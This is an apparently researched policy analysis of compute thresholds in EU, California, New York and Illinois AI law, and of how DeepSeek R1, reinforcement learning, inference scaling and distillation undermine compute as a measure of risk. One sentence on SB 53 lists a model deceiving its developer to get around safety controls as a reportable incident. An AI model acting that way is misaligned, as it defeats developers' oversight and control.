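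*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies the extra duties. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the leading French developer, used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2, so even a modest increase would have put Mistral Large below the threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, supported revising the threshold together with a mechanism for rebutting a model's classification under it. Article 52 already allows such rebuttals, but only as an exception.

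Raising the threshold to the American figure of 10^26 in mid-2025 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and most of the other leading models of the day. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of these, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26. But on Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, the higher threshold would cover 24 models by the end of 2026.

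The Act's wording supports raising the threshold. It ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and a model trained with just over 10^25 operations is no longer one of them. But a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become less dangerous when a competitor releases a larger model. Training methods have also improved, so a model trained with 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with the same number in 2023.

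If the Commission raised the threshold, it could still designate dangerous models that fell below it, but the burden of proof would shift from developers to officials. The Commission would have to find such a model, test it and make the case for designating it, and the developer would have no extra duties until then. Officials would therefore avoid dealing with many harmless models, but they would need to be better at spotting dangerous ones.

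Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. They forecast that this would cover about 15 new models a year, a steady workload for a regulator. They note that its merits depend on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. It would also be harder for developers to plan around, because they would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which rivals often keep secret.

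The Commission was due to brief governments on its plans on 18 September 2025. The following month its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on general-purpose models, listed in MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Their subjects included the compute threshold, how to recognise high-impact capabilities, whether safety tests can measure systemic risk, and whether a model's reach should count. The Commission would have to answer these questions to rely less on compute.

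In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to do so and tens more models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi described a tension between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable for companies.

The EU amended the AI Act that summer, mostly to deal with other problems. The amendment delayed many of the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Article 51 in the amended text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers on the basis of that threshold.

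### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could rule on rebuttals and designate models, but it could not punish anyone for ignoring the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The summer's amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain products built on general-purpose models. It also let the office carry out inspections and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as a violation continues.

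Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with systemic risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the code, and may reduce its fine if it has. A developer that doesn't sign must explain how it meets the law by other means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

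The Commission sent its first known requests in late August. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report. It has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that it suspects a violation. Epoch AI's list from the previous year had only 12 developers, so either many more companies have crossed 10^25 since then, or the Commission also wrote to some that have not.

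Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has defended the Act, saying it can keep up with AI and that the EU has sufficient tools against systems that escape human control. She pointed to the advice of the scientific panel's 60 experts, whose alerts are the main outside check on dangerous models below the threshold.

The Commission has not yet settled how to judge the evidence it receives. Its guidelines acknowledge that the companies that test models for developers are still new to the work and may use inconsistent methods. According to the guidelines, the AI Office might have to establish a common approach. The Commission also cannot enforce the rules on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, until August 2027.

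## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and borrowed its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month after it passed. California kept the threshold in a milder law it passed in 2025, and New York and Illinois then copied much of that law.

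### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that explained how it would test for danger. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight; or something comparably severe. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much besides training and testing.

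The bill would also have required developers to get an outside audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the market price of the compute used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could have sought these penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

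This resembles Heim and Koessler's scheme of using compute as a first filter. But several of the more demanding duties, such as security against sophisticated attackers, applied before any test results existed.

### How the definition changed

Most of the argument over the bill's scope concerned two words, "covered model". Legislators rewrote the definition three times in as many months.

| Version | A new model | A fine-tuned version of a covered model |
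|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Remains the original developer's, however much it has changed |
| Early June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | Becomes a separate model above 25% of the original's compute |
| Mid-June 2024 | Same, but a state body can change the number of operations from 2027 | Becomes a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations |
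| August 2024 (final) | Same | Same, but only if the fine-tuning also costs more than $10 million |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains why Wiener chose 10^26 operations. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25. Safety tests had found warning signs in them but no dangerous abilities, so Wiener argued that nobody could rule out such abilities in a model ten times larger without testing it.

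The March version also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks (tests of ability) as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under this clause, a model would still be covered if better training methods later let a developer reach the same ability with a fifth of the compute.

The definition was hard to apply, though. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition of industry associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that developers had "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also posed a risk to small companies, because an ability that only the richest developers could afford in 2024 would be affordable for many others a few years later.

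Wiener removed the performance clause in early June and added the $100 million condition, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. A developer could then work out its training compute and cost from its training plan and the price of cloud computing. The new condition also addressed critics' concern that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations.

Some supporters thought the clearer definition gave up too much. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that the old definition grew stricter over time while the new one grew weaker. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the cost of computing halves every 2.1 years, an estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the same money buys about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and more than 10^27 in 2031. The bill also raised the dollar amount each year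 with inflation. Mowshowitz hoped the weakening would matter little in practice, since the biggest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model.

The rules on fine-tuning were meant instead to settle who is responsible for a model that one company built and another changed. In the early drafts, the original developer could be responsible for a model that somebody else had largely retrained. The 25% rule fixed that, but a company could apply it only if it knew how much compute the original model had taken, so the June draft also required developers to share that information. Replacing the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations avoided this difficulty, which the EU's one-third rule also has.

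The fixed number came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which explained the problem with it in its own analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Under the rule, the original developer stayed responsible for its model until extra training reached almost a third of the threshold for a new model. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. OpenAI told customers that its models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures.

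In response, the committee let a state body update both compute thresholds from 2027. The body could lower the main threshold if models at 10^25 turned out to be dangerous, or raise it if models at 10^26 turned out to be harmless. Only the legislature could change the $100 million condition.

The last revision added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the minimum was meant to protect people who work with open models and that no agency would be able to change it. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the minimum would have made no difference at first. It would have started to matter after about two years of falling prices, or sooner if the state had lowered the compute threshold.

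### The case for the bill

Wiener argued that the bill would spare most small start-ups because it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one (Fortune, 2024). He would have preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one soon.

The bill's supporters stressed how little it required of companies that could afford such sums. *Letter to CA state leadership* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it created no licensing system. The Assembly committee said that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. It also quoted a think tank's warning that rules written after the first concrete harms would almost certainly come too late.

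Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered, cautiously supported it after Wiener adopted several of the company's suggestions. Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" and that it could comply.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, made the best-known argument against the whole approach in a TIME essay, where he wrote that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the maker of a motor cannot control what people build with it, and that the benefit or harm almost always comes from the finished product. Ng had applied the same comparison to compute thresholds in an earlier statement to the US Senate. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than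 a weak one, but still thought it a mistake to judge risk by size.

The comparison fits many of AI's harms. If a company uses a model to reject job applicants unfairly, that company chose the use and can correct it. The comparison fits less well when one person asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, because there is no separate product to inspect and the only business involved may be the one that runs the model. Criminal law already forbids the use, but prosecutors usually act after the fact. A law on applications would also do little if thieves copied a model before its developer released it.

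So the two kinds of law mostly deal with different problems, and a state can have both. SB 1047 did not weaken any existing law on discrimination, fraud or privacy.

### Open models

Developers of open models worried about being held responsible for copies they could no longer control. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which publish or support open AI software, agreed with the aim of responsible development but warned that the bill would harm the open-source community. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, predicted that restrictions on open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying models they can download. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the state's chamber of commerce, reported her view and the chamber's own opposition to the bill.

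The amendments addressed part of this concern. The shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not make someone a developer under the bill. A university laboratory would have had no duties. The leading open model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was below the threshold.

The bill posed a harder problem for future open models, whose developers still had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused a critical harm. The Assembly committee's figures suggest how cheaply someone can change a model's behaviour, and a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If the developer's tests had shown a serious danger, its only lawful choice might have been to keep the model closed. Supporters would say the bill was then working as intended, but Li's students would still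 have lost access to that model.

### Whether it was too early

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, wrote to Wiener that the science was not ready because developers had no standard tests to establish confidently whether a model might cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill also relied on official guidance that nobody had yet written. She thought it focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and too little on misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Wiener replied that the leading developers themselves acknowledged the risks he was addressing.

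Lofgren's point about testing is strongest against the ban on release. A company could run every test available, decide in good faith that the risk was reasonable, and learn from a court years later that it was not. The final text eased this problem by requiring only "reasonable care", a standard judges know from ordinary negligence cases, and by listing factors for them to consider, such as how a developer's precautions compared with those of its rivals. Her objection is weaker against the duties to publish a plan, report incidents and record test results, which would have helped produce the evidence she found missing.

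### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. By his count, California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to using a model's size to measure its danger. Newsom (2024) wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

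Newsom was right that SB 1047 left out small models that may be dangerous. Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biology models. SB 1047 had none, but Newsom could have asked for one. The danger that small models may pose is a reason to cover more models, and it doesn't show that the largest ones are safe enough to leave unregulated.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is close to Ng's argument and has the same weakness. The same model may draft a birthday message for one user and help another break into a computer network, so a developer cannot test for that danger one function at a time.

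His last point was that any framework must keep pace with the technology. The bill would have required a state agency to update its compute thresholds every year, which he did not mention in his message. His criticism applies better to the bill's fixed dollar amounts, which would have limited what the agency could do.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". A year later, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, which uses 10^26 operations as its only test of which models it covers. The new bill omitted the vetoed bill's audits, large penalties and ban on release, which suggests that Newsom could accept size as a measure when the consequences of meeting the threshold were lighter.

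### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to study how the state should govern AI (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). Fei-Fei Li was one of its three leaders. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote up the group's findings in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025.

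The report distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model's abilities, and its effects once people use it. Bommasani and colleagues consider training compute the most attractive measure of resources at present, but advise lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone because it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do or how many people depend on it. Two developers with the same compute budget can get very different results, and for some rules the number of people who depend on a model matters more than its raw ability. The researchers also recommend that a law provide for replacing the measure itself, since changing the compute threshold would not help if compute stopped tracking ability.

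The group's advice leaves lawmakers a good deal of freedom in how they combine two measures. A law can apply to models that meet either test, as the first draft of SB 1047 did, which covers more models than a compute threshold alone, or only to models that meet both, as the final draft did, which covers fewer.

### SB 53: the same threshold with lighter duties

Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, the month after the report appeared. The report's emphasis on transparency probably encouraged him, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

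SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. It sets no minimum training cost. All covered developers have some basic duties, and those with revenue above $500 million have heavier ones. That revenue includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A laboratory that belongs to a large technology company therefore counts its parent's revenue, but a laboratory in which that company holds a minority stake usually does not count the company's revenue.

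The heavier duties apply only when both conditions are met, which exempts large companies in other industries that only experiment with AI. But neither condition measures what the model can do, so combining them, as advised, doesn't make the law much better at targeting risk.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website with each new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The EU instead has developers send comparable information to regulators. Developers in California must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. These include theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls (National Law Review, *California Transparency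 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what level of risk triggers a response and which precautions they take. Their transparency reports must summarise the results of those assessments. About every three months, they also send the emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company. This requirement covers harm that a model can do before it reaches customers, which a law on products would not cover.

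SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and sets no level of risk at which a release becomes illegal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended an earlier draft to require outside audits of developers' work, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left this requirement out.

### New York changes its test

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a definition much like the final one in SB 1047. It applied to developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it early in 2026. National Law Review's *New York's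 RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the agreement replaced the compute-cost condition with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

This changed which developers carry the heavier duties. The original act would have applied in full to a laboratory that spends $300 million on compute and has hardly any sales, while the amended act gives it only the basic duties. The amended act also gives those basic duties to developers whose models cost less than $100 million, whom the original would not have covered.

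The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act does not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model.

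### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same two thresholds as the California and New York laws, but goes further than either by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The act also includes rules on the auditors' access and on publishing their findings (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

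In California and New York, the public mostly has to trust a developer's claim that it follows its own framework. An auditor with access to internal records can check that claim. But a compliance audit does little to show whether the framework is good, because a developer that promised very little and did all of it could receive a clean report.

Illinois also gives developers less time than California to report incidents. They have 72 hours to inform both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). The act reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot add their own rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

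| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties | No separate tier | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
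| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028, large developers |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

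For a company that barely counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to €15 million. The difference is greater for larger companies because the state fines are fixed amounts. For the largest developers, bad publicity and lawsuits are probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

California has also made the threshold harder to change than SB 1047 would have. That bill would have let an agency set a new threshold by regulation. Now the state's Department of Technology can only recommend one, and the legislature has to pass it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly over its ability to keep pace with the technology, but the law he signed is less able to do so. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a section on rulemaking authority, which could let state officials settle details without a new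 statute.

### A developer with only the basic duties

Suppose that a start-up trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens and releases it in all three states in February 2027. The rule of thumb from the first section gives its training compute:

6 × 200 billion × 100 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26

The start-up is therefore a frontier developer. It has raised $3 billion, but its revenue in 2026 was only $120 million and none of its investors controls it, so it is not a large frontier developer.

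In California, the start-up must publish the transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and it must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Illinois requires much the same report, including a way for the public to contact the company, according to Crowell & Moring. In practice, the start-up will usually have to report incidents within Illinois's 72-hour deadline. It does not have to publish a safety framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it will not need an auditor in 2028.

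A smaller frontier developer also faces little punishment in California if it ignores the basic duties, because the law's $1 million penalty applies to large frontier developers, according to National Law Review. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

Under SB 1047, by contrast, the start-up would have had no duties, because its training run costs about $83 million at Clark's 2024 prices, less than the bill's $100 million threshold. Training on 50% more tokens would have raised the cost to $125 million, and every duty in the bill would have applied at once. Under the newer laws, duties increase in two smaller steps.

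The second jump depends on revenue rather than the model. If the start-up's sales reach $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028 and must write a framework for a model that may not have changed since its release. The laws rest on the reasonable assumption that a company with more revenue can afford more precautions, but $3 billion from investors would pay for them just as well.

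### Enforcement so far

California's law is the only one of the three that developers must already follow, because New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect yet.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is responsible for enforcing the law. In late 2025 he announced that his office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Jenner & Block reported. At a conference in Washington in February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law after a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that audits could return under California's next governor if Congress or the Trump administration does not override the state laws first.

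Without audits, Bonta's office can easily see whether a developer has published its framework, but not whether the developer follows it. The office depends largely on developers' own incident reports and on employees willing to come forward for evidence of compliance. Illinois will be the first state with another source of evidence, once its auditors start work in 2028.

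## DeepSeek, reasoning models and the limits of training compute

A compute threshold works only if dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that cast doubt on this. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, on difficult tests in mathematics and programming. Its training took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the American threshold.

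### The DeepSeek calculation

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters that activates 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb from the first section gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The company's chip-hours fit this estimate. Pre-training took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For the estimate to be right, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for this kind of chip. At $2 per chip-hour, all of V3's training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. SB 1047's cost condition of $100 million was almost 18 times as high.

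*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the further training that produced R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total. R1's training compute was therefore probably around 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition for high-school students) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
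| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. R1 was far behind o1 in factual recall, but it caught up in programming, which is one of the abilities that lawmakers worry about.

Both DeepSeek models are above the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, but DeepSeek would have to assess their systemic risks only if the Commission designated them. Neither is a frontier model under the American state laws.

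### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this reduction a compute efficiency gain. If a new method needs a third of the operations, the gain is three. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by this gain, or the number of operations that the older method would have needed.

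*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the yearly gain by looking for models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. Where it finds at least three, it fits a line through them to estimate how quickly the required compute falls.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold each year. It also quotes a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates about 60-fold. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would, in three years, take about 4 × 10^24 at Epoch AI's rate and 5 × 10^20 at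 MIRI's.

MIRI's figure is high partly because of its method, which tracks the lowest training compute yet used to reach each score on an index of tests. The figure therefore probably also includes gains from reinforcement learning and from copying stronger models, which makes it a poor measure of algorithms alone. It may still be the more useful figure for a regulator, because a model that catches up using little compute is equally dangerous whatever reduced the compute it needed.

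There is also evidence that small developers benefit less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between parameters and training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scale, so part of the apparent progress came from using more compute. This supports compute thresholds, though the period studied ends before the methods behind R1 appeared.

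None of the European or American thresholds adjusts for efficiency, so an operation in 2026 counts the same as one in 2023. Lawmakers could instead set a threshold in effective compute, such as 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency, much as they adjust a sum of money for inflation. Heim and Koessler consider this highly promising, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate it. After three years, thresholds adjusted using Epoch AI's and MIRI's rates of efficiency improvement would differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

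### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on its own, in an experimental model called R1-Zero. It gave the pre-trained V3 questions with answers that a program could check, and the model made 16 attempts at each. The program scored every attempt, and the computers compared each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

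Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The computers then adjust the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.)

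DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of good reasoning. During 10,400 rounds of training, its answers grew longer and more often included checks of its own work and attempts at other approaches. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added ordinary fine-tuning, mainly to make the reasoning readable and to improve the model at other tasks.

OpenAI used similar methods on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later training. With the new methods, they could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further would now need $20 million of pre-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from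 limited data and varies between tests.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. If GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken 10^27 operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the better model.

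Compute for reinforcement learning counts toward the thresholds in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. But every operation counts equally, so training that greatly improves a model may add little to its total compute. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 added about 5% to the total and doubled the score on AIME, a mathematics exam.

This mismatch shrinks as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cited an estimate that they could increase that compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training within eight months. After that, developers could keep up the pace only by expanding their whole compute budget just as fast. Epoch AI therefore expected the decline in training compute with GPT-5 to be temporary, with GPT-6 needing more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in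 AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year.

### More computation at inference

R1 often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Each token takes computation, so R1 uses more computation on a hard question than a model that answers directly. A user can increase the computation further by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

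Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens to compute thresholds if developers mostly improve their models this way. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective power of ten = power of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × power of ten of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, V3 would need about five times the normal inference compute to match a model at the European threshold, and about 130 times to match one at the American threshold.

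The rule holds only on average. Extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers or that take people a long time, and it helps little with questions that a person either knows the answer to or doesn't. Many methods also stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference. Ord thought developers were raising this limit quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

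The compute needed for inference also limits the damage. A company that uses 100 times as much compute on each task can run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. That would hold back someone who wants to flood the internet with propaganda much more than someone who needs to find one serious flaw in a program.

None of the thresholds counts the computation a finished model uses for inference. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises this gap in the EU's law and the revoked American order. Counting inference would be difficult, because the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord offers a compromise that covers any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that has been trained further to benefit from heavy inference. R1 would have met the second condition, but so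 would many harmless reasoning models, and officials would have to decide which further training qualifies.

Another possibility is to monitor inference where it happens, for example at the companies that rent out chips. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

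Developers can also use inference during training, by letting a model reason at length, keeping its best answers and training the next model on them. The EU generally counts the compute used to generate such data, so if developers do more of this, the total counted under EU rules will reflect more of what makes their models capable.

### Distillation from stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this by fine-tuning six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 805,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an early version of R1. It reports that the fine-tuned models reasoned better than the ordinary versions.

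The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and DeepSeek went through them at most three times. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that comes to:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21

This is one four-thousandth of the European threshold. The EU also counts the student's own pre-training and the operations the teacher used to write the examples, which were only about 3 × 10^20 for the examples DeepSeek kept. It does not count the teacher's pre-training. The American state laws add up a model's original training and its later modifications, so they also leave out the teacher's training.

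If the teacher model's training compute were included, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a few thousand of a frontier model's answers would be classified as a frontier model. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum amount of distillation for the rule to apply, and developers would need to know how much compute was used to train the teacher, which its owner may keep secret.

A developer may use a teacher model without knowing it. DeepSeek says that it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not include these answers deliberately. Other developers who train on the open web could pick up such text too.

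The law firm Fenwick's commentary, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that EU officials could still designate a strong student model below the threshold. California, New York and Illinois have no such alternative.

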